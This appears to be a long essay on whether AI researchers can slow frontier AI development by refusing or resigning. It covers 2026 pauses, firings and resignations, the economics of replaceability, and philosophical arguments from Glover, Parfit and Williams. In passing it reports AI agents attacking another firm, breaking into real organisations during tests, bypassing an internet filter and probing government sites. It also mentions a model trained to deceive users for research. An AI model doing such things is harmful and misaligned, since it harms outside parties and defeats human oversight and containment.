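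Politicians did respond. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. This was the kind of signal effect the SDI boycotters had hoped for, and it came much faster. Anthropic's business suffered no obvious harm. On 19 November the company's shares began trading after an offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion, while Coxon stood with protesters outside its headquarters. By then he thought only political action would slow the companies down.

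### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. If staff pressure caused this, it would be the best evidence so far that AI researchers can slow development without leaving, so it matters whether the pressure came first.

| Date | Staff action or company decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack |
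| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The same attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly set up tests |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | |
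| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training and other work with its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter during training on 20 September |
| 28 September | Reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |

The August pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI gave the dates of its pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic announced its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Both companies had paused before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot have caused the pauses. *Pacing the Frontier* came earlier, but it did not ask any company to stop. OpenAI had also just found out that its own agents had attacked another firm, which is reason enough for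 a company to stop training similar agents even if no employee complains.

OpenAI's broader pause in September came after two weeks of protest. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) gives the company's explanation, that an agent had slipped past a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer. The two reports differ on which incident mattered, but neither mentions pressure from staff. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported citing the *Wall Street Journal*, followed a test result.

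A company would rather attribute a pause to a security problem than admit that its employees had forced it, so these explanations can't establish whether employees played a part. Even after an incident, executives have to choose how much to stop and for how long, and frightened staff may have influenced that choice. The most direct evidence comes from an article in *The Irish Times* that first appeared in *The New York Times*. It relied on a dozen employees across the companies, six of whom said that workers were urging top executives to pause until there were proper safeguards. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

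Altman answered that OpenAI could "potentially" pace its development, perhaps with several other laboratories, though some might not agree, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. He had also told White House officials in July that AI needed to be paced. Employees were pushing for something he already said he favoured in principle, so his remarks at the meeting do not show that they had changed his mind. The companies also worried that competition law might forbid them to agree on a slowdown.

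Staff are slightly more likely to have influenced Amodei's essay of 12 September. He published it four days after Coxon's post and wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match this. Anthropic had been making similar arguments since June, and work on the 3,800-word essay may well have begun before Coxon quit. But the timing at least suggests that the reaction to Coxon made it harder to keep talking about caution without promising something.

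Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies are afraid their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. This is a plausible reason to expect staff pressure to work, and Google's retreat over Maven in 2018 fits it. In Wiblin's recent example, the pressure came from outside critics as well as staff. After Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it very difficult for the government to halt dangerous AI development, people attacked it online, and the company promised to rewrite part of it. Wiblin thought the rewrite would still leave the central problem in place, and urged employees to keep objecting.

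The pauses did not last long enough to stop new releases. By 19 November, less than two months after its broad pause, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*. He also described OpenAI's newly arrived outside evaluators as "somewhat embedded".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. None of them had resigned or refused work. Most concerned AI employees have chosen to stay and object, and the dismissals may have made doing so look more dangerous.

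OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and said "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove that access when she asked.

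On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies, including the committee formed the month Leike left. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and denied leaking to the press concerns that the newest models were harder to monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for abandoning outside auditors, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

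OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, but would not explain how.

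Outsiders can't judge this dispute without knowing what the further breach was. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, including safety staff, but the effect of a dismissal on other employees depends on what they believe happened. When a Pentagon nominee said in 1985 that he was not keen to fund outspoken critics, researchers knew that public criticism might lose them a grant. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee who dealt with outside auditors could not tell what was safe to say to them.

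### Military work, and the missing strike

Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October 2026 because of Google's military work. She did not work on weapons herself; she had used machine learning to help electricity grids route power. She told the news programme *Democracy Now!* that she could not go on talking about benefiting humanity while her company was "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza. A United Nations commission of inquiry has also made the charge of genocide, which Israel strongly rejects. Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians. Liguori wanted to avoid complicity, which for her included doing harmless work for an employer whose other contracts she opposed.

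She was impatient with the resignations over superintelligence. In her view, talk of rogue AI lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now about who may use their systems. Coxon would presumably reply that those executives are also choosing to race. Both objected to decisions by management, but if Google cancelled its military contracts, an employee who agreed with Liguori might be satisfied, while Coxon's complaint would remain.

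Before she resigned, Liguori tried most of the milder options. According to HR NEWS, she joined a union drive at DeepMind in London and helped organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026, with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". In April, the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract, she began what she called a personal "sick-out", using sick leave and holiday to stop working. This withheld only her own labour, and only for as long as her leave lasted. She concluded that petitions were not enough and that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike that year.

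As of late November 2026, nobody at a frontier AI company is known to have organised such a strike over safety. In September, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". The campaign group Irreplaceable called a *National Walkout to Freeze AI* for 20 October, but this was an appeal to the general public, and its partners included a nurses' union and environmental groups.

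In November, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* described a possible collective refusal. OpenAI's managers might order researchers to adopt a model design that is harder to monitor. The researchers would first ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it instead, and would then refuse together. This is so far only a proposal. The researchers would be refusing assigned work, as Google's nine engineers did, but their refusal would concern the AI systems themselves.

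## The argument that someone else will do the work

A researcher who is thinking of refusing to build advanced AI will soon hear that somebody else will build it anyway. People said the same about weapons research long before. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If I refuse the job, another person will take it.
2. That person will do the work as well as I would have done, and as soon.
3. My taking the job therefore changes no outcome, and an act that changes no outcome cannot be wrong.
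4. So I have no reason to refuse.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover observed in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer. If scientists may build weapons because someone else would do it anyway, the same reasoning seems to excuse murder for money. The argument therefore fails as a general excuse, but it is harder to say which of its steps is wrong.

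### Replacement is usually partial

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, made *replaceability* one of its key ideas when it started. Its example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have performed most of them in her absence, her choice of career has saved far fewer than 100 lives. The same reasoning seemed to reduce the harm a person does by taking a harmful job.

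Benjamin Todd took much of this back in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He apologised because the organisation had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Replacement does make a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but nobody had shown that it makes the impact negligible. Todd wrote that if replacement halves the impact, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

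Basic economics gives a rough idea of how large the reduction is. In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014) asked how many jobs an occupation gains when one person joins it. The same reasoning works in reverse for someone who leaves or refuses to join.

If one worker withdraws, employers are one worker short at the old wage, so they bid it up slightly. At the higher wage, some employers do without a worker and some people join from elsewhere. The wage stops rising when the number of posts employers have given up plus the number of newcomers equals one.

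How much of the gap is closed by lost posts and how much by newcomers depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. Economists measure this by *elasticity*, the percentage change in the number of workers wanted, or available, when the wage changes by one percent. If *d* is the size of the elasticity of demand and *s* is the elasticity of supply, then for each one percent rise in the wage, employers cut *d* percent of their posts and *s* percent more people offer to work. Together these changes close a gap of *s* + *d* percent, of which lost posts account for *d*. Employment therefore falls by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a worker, and newcomers replace the rest.

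If 300 people quit an industry of 10,000 for reasons of conscience, and *d* is 1 and *s* is 2, wages rise by about one percent. Employers then cut about 100 posts, and about 200 newcomers fill the other vacancies. The industry ends up with about 100 fewer workers, or one fewer for every three who quit.

| Kind of occupation | *d* | *s* | Fall in employment when one worker refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
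| Outsiders can easily move in | 1 | 2 | One third |
| Both sides respond equally | 1 | 1 | One half |
| Workers are attached to the field and outsiders rarely join | 2 | 1 | Two thirds |
| The number of posts is fixed and there is a queue | 0 | 1 | None |
| Nobody else can do the work | 1 | 0 | One |

The elasticities in the table are invented, and real ones are hard to find. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites an estimate of 1.3 to 3.8 for the supply of nurses to an individual hospital, and a revised estimate of 0.1. If *d* were 1, the effect of one refusal under those estimates would be between a fifth and nine-tenths of a worker.

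A single refusal can have an effect on average, even though a large company will not redo its hiring plans because one applicant said no. If it takes 1,000 refusals to make the company change its plans by 1,000 posts, each refusal has roughly one chance in a thousand of triggering that change. Its average effect is therefore about one post, the same as if the company had responded a little each time.

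The model works best for occupations with many employers and many similar workers, and it stops being useful in the last two rows of the table. If a medical school has a fixed number of places, a student who turns one down lets in the next person on the list. SDIO's university office, with its claimed surplus of applicants, was probably close to this. At the other extreme, the charity evaluator GiveWell had openly said that it struggled to find suitable people, so a job that someone turned down there might well have stayed empty.

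The model also assumes that people decide separately, but leaders influence what others decide. Suppose a respected head of research resigns and five colleagues follow. Even if newcomers replace two-thirds of the six, the project is still two people short, and it has lost the person the others were willing to follow.

Counting workers also leaves out their skill and the time a replacement needs to learn the job. Employers usually offer a job to the best candidate first, so the replacement is likely to be somewhat worse at it, and sometimes much worse if the job requires unusual skills. Peter Hagelstein was apparently very hard to replace at Livermore, but nobody noticed a gap when Rotblat left Los Alamos. Even an equally good replacement has to learn the work, which may take months.

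The replacement also leaves some other job, and the refuser takes a different one. 80,000 Hours calls these ripple effects complicated, and they can be good or bad. If a company fills a weapons post with a chemist who would otherwise have worked on vaccines, vaccine research loses a chemist, but it gains one if the refuser goes to work on vaccines himself.

### When a refusal really changes nothing

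Suppose, though, that an equally able replacement could start immediately. This case is difficult for *consequentialists*, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011) notes that when many people together cause a harm but no single person makes a difference, consequentialism appears to fail "even in its own favored terrain".

Glover, a consequentialist, began with people who say that their own share is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, although the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person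 has caused a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to notice. He called this the principle of divisibility.

This is a good answer to an engineer who says he is one of thousands, but not to one who says someone else would do the same work in his place. If one bandit had stayed at home and his cousin had gone instead, the villagers would have lost just as many beans.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either. The philosopher David Lyons argued that the question must include everything relevant about the situation. On that view, the scientist should ask what would happen if everyone with his skills took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, so the question gives him no new reason to refuse.

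Glover relied instead on side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for a more useful project. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of such work among his colleagues, whereas if he took the job, the rejected candidates would only complain about the job market. He can also campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job intending to work slowly, he would have to deceive people all day and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. The number of refusals can matter too, because of what Glover called *spirals*. One refusal may make the next easier, just as a small party that gains votes looks more electable and so gains more.

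These reasons are not always decisive. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, and accepted that the balance of consequences might favour taking the job. Most of the side effects he listed are forms of the signal effect, so they are weaker for someone who refuses in silence.

Derek Parfit tried to answer this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong if it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". On this view, a laboratory's researchers could together be responsible for a dangerous system even if no single one of them was needed to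 build it.

Parfit's rule works less well for a replacement who is only waiting. Both gunmen fire, but the chemist who would have taken the job has done no weapons research, so it is unclear what he and the man who took it have done together. Parfit also thought that a waiting replacement matters when the work is good. In his example, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in. If one of the four could save ten other people elsewhere, Parfit says that person should go, because the miners will be rescued anyway.

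Parfit later gave up the appeal to what people do together. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine", and that the expected effects of each act are enough. If two gunmen do not know about each other, each has reason to believe that he is killing someone, so each acts wrongly. If each is certain that the other will fire, and they have not conspired, Parfit thought that whether they act wrongly depends on why they fire.

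This change helps the refuser more than it seems to, because the question becomes what he has reason to expect rather than what will happen. Hardly anyone who turns down a job can be certain that an equally good replacement will start on the same day. Parfit discusses cases in which no one can improve the outcome alone but enough people acting together could. He argues that if trying requires no sacrifice, even the slightest chance that enough others will try is a sufficient reason to do it. A tiny chance can also justify a real sacrifice if the stakes are large. In 1984 he had pointed out that one chance in a hundred million of deciding an American presidential election can justify the trouble of voting, because the result affects some two hundred million people.

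Refusing a job usually requires a much larger sacrifice than voting does. A researcher may lose a salary and perhaps the chance to do useful work, so she has to estimate how likely others are to refuse too. Depending on that estimate, refusing may or may not be worthwhile, and the argument from replacement no longer proves that it is pointless.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that such estimates could not settle the matter. In *Utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973), he described George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's health is poor. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies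 that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. That is partly why he wants George to have it.

George therefore has a stronger reason to accept the job than the four-step argument provides, because refusing would make things slightly worse. According to utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism in which the goal is the greatest total happiness, he should obviously take the job, but Williams thought this answer was wrong.

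Williams objected to what he called *negative responsibility*, the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He thought each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is also a commitment, something he takes seriously as part of what his life is about, rather than just one preference among others. Williams thought it absurd to expect George to drop it because another man's enthusiasm had changed the result of the calculation. He wrote that this would be, in the most literal sense, an attack on George's *integrity*.

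Complicity is a related reason to refuse, but it concerns the wrong and its victims, not the refuser's own life. 80,000 Hours gives the example that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. The zealous chemist has no objection to the work, so he could take the job without losing his integrity, but if the work is wrong he would still be complicit in it. For George, both reasons count against accepting, and neither is weaker because someone else would take the job.

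But complicity only matters if the project is wrong. It is easier to show that a hired killing is wrong than that AI research is, because AI research might cure diseases as well as cause disasters. A researcher who believes the work is good on balance will see nothing to be complicit in, though he may be mistaken.

Glover replied to Williams on behalf of the consequentialists. He discussed a principle from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a brave man does not take part in lies. Lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live like this, and thought their example did a great deal of good in the Soviet Union. But he thought that someone who follows the principle even when it makes the results worse is avoiding wrongdoing himself while other people probably suffer for it, which shows too much concern for his own virtue.

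He drew a comparison with an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them off and shouts that it is her onion. The onion breaks, and she falls back in.

Clean hands are a much weaker objection when the replacement is no worse than the refuser. If the work will go on in exactly the same way without me, my refusal costs other people nothing, and only my family and I pay for it. So those who say that refusing makes no difference cannot also complain that it sacrifices others. They have shown at most that I may take the job, and they have given me no reason to want it beyond the salary. The complaint has force only in a case like George's, where the replacement would do more harm. (Whether that is true at AI companies depends on whether the people who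 replace refusers are less careful.)

Williams did not think integrity always takes priority. In his second story, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill them all. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. He thought it might matter, among other things, that the people at risk are real and present, not hypothetical or in the future.

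An AI researcher who says that she must join a company because more people will die if she doesn't claims to be in Jim's position. Usually she is closer to George's. Jim can see the captives and has the captain's offer, while the researcher has a forecast of what her company and its rivals will do and how much she can influence either. If her forecast is right, far more than nineteen lives may depend on her choice, so she can't dismiss it. But she would need much better evidence than she is likely to have to make refusing look like the old woman's kick.

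### Scarce researchers and rival companies

Refusals seem likely to have a real effect in frontier AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes companies repeatedly paying to recruit or keep people from "the same small circle". Even enormous pay does not reliably keep them. Four co-founders of the well-funded start-up Thinking Machines Lab left within a year. Such departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain.

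This sounds like the bottom row of the table, where nobody else can do the work, but the formula depends on demand as well as supply. Very rich companies may hire almost as many people when pay rises, so *d* could be small too. A refusal then raises salaries until somebody moves from a university, a bank or another branch of computing. That already seems to be happening for ordinary engineers. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that its headcount had grown more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. A company that can grow that fast can probably replace most of the people who turn it down, though perhaps not the few whose ideas the others depend on.

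Most of the moves Axios describes were also from one AI company to another. Lilian Weng reportedly left Thinking Machines for OpenAI, to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. These departures may have hurt the companies the researchers left, but they took nobody away from the field, and a researcher who moves to a competitor speeds up its work.

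Companies also argue that others would do the work if they stopped. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own, because a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. He also reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. A government can make the same argument about a foreign country. Even if every employee of one company refused, other companies could continue, and if every American company stopped, companies elsewhere might not.

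A rival company, like a rival chemist, is an imperfect replacement. If the rival is six months behind, a company that withdraws may delay the work by several months, though by less than six if its customers, investors and staff move to the rival. People can also be wrong about their rivals, as the Manhattan Project's scientists were about Germany. AI companies have much better information, since they can use each other's products within hours of release. Their claim that someone else would carry on is probably true, at least for now.

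Every company in the AI race can claim that the others would do the work anyway. If each keeps going only because the rest would, they may all go faster than any of them wants to. Each company then has good reason to think that stopping alone would achieve little, but not to think that nobody is responsible for the result.

### When AI does the research

Until recently, a scientist who refused could only be replaced by another person. Now AI systems do part of the work of building AI, and a company can hand a refuser's tasks to software. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and describe its own operations. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate of how much of its research and development its model directs. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level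 tech jobs?* cover a study of Anthropic's workforce that the company wrote with two outside researchers.

| Anthropic's own figures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Average code contributed per engineer per day | The 2024 average | More than 45 times as much (July to September 2026) |
| Hours worked by AI agents compared with their human users | Passed human hours in March 2026 | Six times as many (August 2026) |
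| Junior share of technical hires | 27% (early 2025) | 9% (2026) |

Claude also wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to the filing that Business Standard reports. Since April, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its staff costs, excluding stock pay, every month.

There are good reasons to treat these numbers cautiously. Anthropic gave some of them to investors, who would like to hear that the company can grow without hiring as many people. A list price is a poor measure of what the work is worth, and the workforce study warns that more code is not necessarily better code. The 26 percent figure depends on what counts as "leading", which here meant work under human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledged in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace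 of AI development. But even if the true figures are half as large, they have risen very quickly.

The employment formula measures jobs, but refusers care about what gets built, so automation makes it a poor guide. If software can do a refuser's tasks, the company may not fill the post. Employment then falls by a full worker, which looks like a successful refusal, although the project has lost nothing.

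So far, though, Anthropic's staff may have become harder to do without. The agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, decide something or approve their work, according to Business Today. One engineer quoted by NDTV described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". If human attention is what the company lacks most, a researcher who leaves takes away more than her own work, because she also leaves a number of agents without direction. The company can give her agents to a colleague, but he has agents waiting too. (An idle agent is cheap, so the 80 percent does not tell us how much useful work the company loses by the delay.)

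This extra power belongs mainly to experienced people. Hiring managers at Anthropic now look more for autonomy and judgement than for specific technical skills, and around a third of its machine-learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. A beginner who refuses to write code that Claude can write will not slow anything down. But Anthropic was still hiring more technical staff overall, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI cannot yet build its successors on its own.

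Researchers' power to slow the work by refusing is therefore probably shrinking at the bottom of the profession, and may be growing for a while near the top. That growth is unlikely to last if agents learn to make the decisions they now leave to people. Axios reports that some researchers already worry that their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time, because AI may eventually automate much of the work. The power to slow the work by refusing has the same time limit. A researcher who plans to stay until the systems become clearly dangerous, and only then refuse to work, is assuming that the company will still need her. By then, her refusal might have an effect mainly through what she could tell other people.

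## Staying inside, leaving, and pledges that bind only when enough have signed

Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both worked at Anthropic and largely agreed about the danger of AI. Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, has stayed even though he also thinks AI might kill everyone. Coxon resigned. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on, but he also set out a plan for continuing the work. So the choice between staying and leaving depends less on how dangerous AI is than on what a worried employee can do about it.

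### The case for staying

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they believed leading on safety "requires building advanced models". Coxon wrote in a resignation post, which Nolan quotes, that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. In June 2026, Anthropic made the argument more carefully, writing that slowing down would be good but might put everyone in more danger if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up (quoted in Olson, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*).

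To support this, Anthropic would have to show that it is more careful than its rivals and that its lead makes the world safer. The incidents of 2026 do little to support the first claim, since Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, as OpenAI's did. For the second, Amodei appeals to a "race to the top", in which safety methods spread from the leading developers to the rest. Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators is a modest example. A rival copying something expensive would be a better one, and we may soon see whether any rival will. On 2 December 2026 Amodei announced several measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*.

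Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, doubts that the first company to build self-improving AI would pull decisively ahead. He told Olson he expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve. If he is right, being first matters much less, and Anthropic loses its best reason to hurry.

For an individual employee, the argument also assumes that careful people change what their company does. The best evidence would be a plan that management dropped, at some loss to the company, because staff objected. Google's retreat from Project Maven in 2018 fits fairly well. For Anthropic, the evidence is mostly lists of good and bad decisions, such as those Amodei and the company's critic Nathan Calvin exchanged in public. The blogger Zvi goes through them in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei pointed to very strict filtering of biological questions, the delayed release of the Mythos model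 and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and to a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

Zvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making the decisions on Amodei's list. But executives may have made them without pressure from staff, in which case they are evidence about Amodei and not about his staff's influence. The abandoned commitment is a bigger problem for those who stay, because a written promise to stop is what a careful employee would hope to get from management. Staff also can't influence decisions they don't hear about. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted its draft federal law privately, in a way that made it very hard for insiders to object.

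Some former employees say their influence was an illusion. *New York* magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese account of the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员,开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司?* (不懂经, 2026), reports the complaint that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. However, these eight are a biased sample, because people who got their way had less reason to leave.

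It is easier to show that insiders see dangers early. In 2023 Hubinger was training a version of Claude to deceive its users, to test whether standard training would remove the deception. He could hardly have done this without access to the model. Outsiders have since gained some access. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools. But the deal excluded the designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that October had worried that some new designs might make AI systems harder to understand, and for now only employees can warn the public about such designs.

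The remaining premise is that a less careful person would take the job. One reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal to researchers to quit, argued that the replacement would probably be "almost as good as you at capacity research but care far less" about the risk of extinction. Testing this would require comparing the people who refuse such jobs with those who then accept them, and nobody seems to have done so. A little indirect evidence comes from Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired. She guessed that the 1,386 people who had by then signed *Pacing the Frontier* were about 8 to 10 percent of all frontier-company staff, as Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. So an average employee who replaced a signer would probably not have signed, but might still be worried, since plenty of worried people don't sign petitions.

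How much a replacement's attitude matters depends on the job. Someone who decides whether a model is safe to release uses her caution every week. Coxon worked on pretraining, where careful and careless researchers both make the model more capable, and on most days their work probably looks much the same. The reply accounts for this, since its case for staying is that the careful researcher will still be in the laboratory when many workers try to persuade their bosses to pause. Until then she speeds up the work, so staying helps only if that attempt happens and she joins it.

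### The case for leaving

The most common complaint about careful people at AI companies is that their presence makes the work look respectable. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere but objects that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Mikhail Samin, another critic, thinks Anthropic's public talk about safety attracts talented recruits who are worried about AI, as OpenAI's non-profit structure did earlier.

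Evidence for this would be statements from recruits, investors or officials that they trusted a company because of the careful people in it. The SDI office was unusually frank about wanting professors for their prestige. AI companies have not been as frank, but one case looks similar. According to 不懂经, Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss the morals of its models and declined to explain how their advice would affect its decisions. One guest wondered whether the company only wanted religious credibility.

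However, if a company does need careful staff for its reputation, those staff have leverage over it. Wiblin's claim that the companies are afraid of losing talented people supports both sides, because the staff's presence helps the company and their threat to leave might therefore change what it does.

Another argument for leaving is that an employee's judgement gradually adapts to the employer. Several people who left Anthropic have described something like this. Mrinank Sharma wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, told Anthropic's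 employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics.

The fullest account comes from Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in about September 2026 and published a letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. According to IT之家's summary, he wrote that Anthropic keeps building more powerful models largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead. He worried that this gives the company a standing incentive to think badly of its competitors, since its own work would be harder to justify if they were decent people. He had once called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind". He had been frightened of OpenAI himself, and had come to think that he had been too prejudiced against Altman. He still praised Amodei as a leader who cared about his employees.

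These are the recollections of people who had already decided to leave, and they may have adapted too. Zarkesh talked to hundreds of people in AI and the media after he left and grew more certain that he had been right. It would be more convincing to ask the same people about the risks before they join a company, while they work there and after they leave. But Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", so long service doesn't seem to dull people's sense of danger, though it could still affect what they think they should do about the danger.

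Employees may also be careful about what they say. Before starting at Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith published a long essay about his reasons for joining, and mentioned that he had shown it to the company's communications staff first. He said he was speaking only for himself, but readers can't tell whether he changed anything after the staff saw it. They wouldn't have that doubt about a writer with no employer to consult.

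Leaving is also supposed to make a warning more credible. September 2026 offers a rough test. A day or two before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a far more senior figure, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki kept his job, and it was Coxon's post that set off the public argument.

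This suggests that quitting adds something to a warning, but the two warnings also differed in other ways. Coxon wrote about gambling with people's lives, which is easier to grasp than monitoring, the subject of the other warning. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes much of the post's reach to its timing, as does Lichtenberg.

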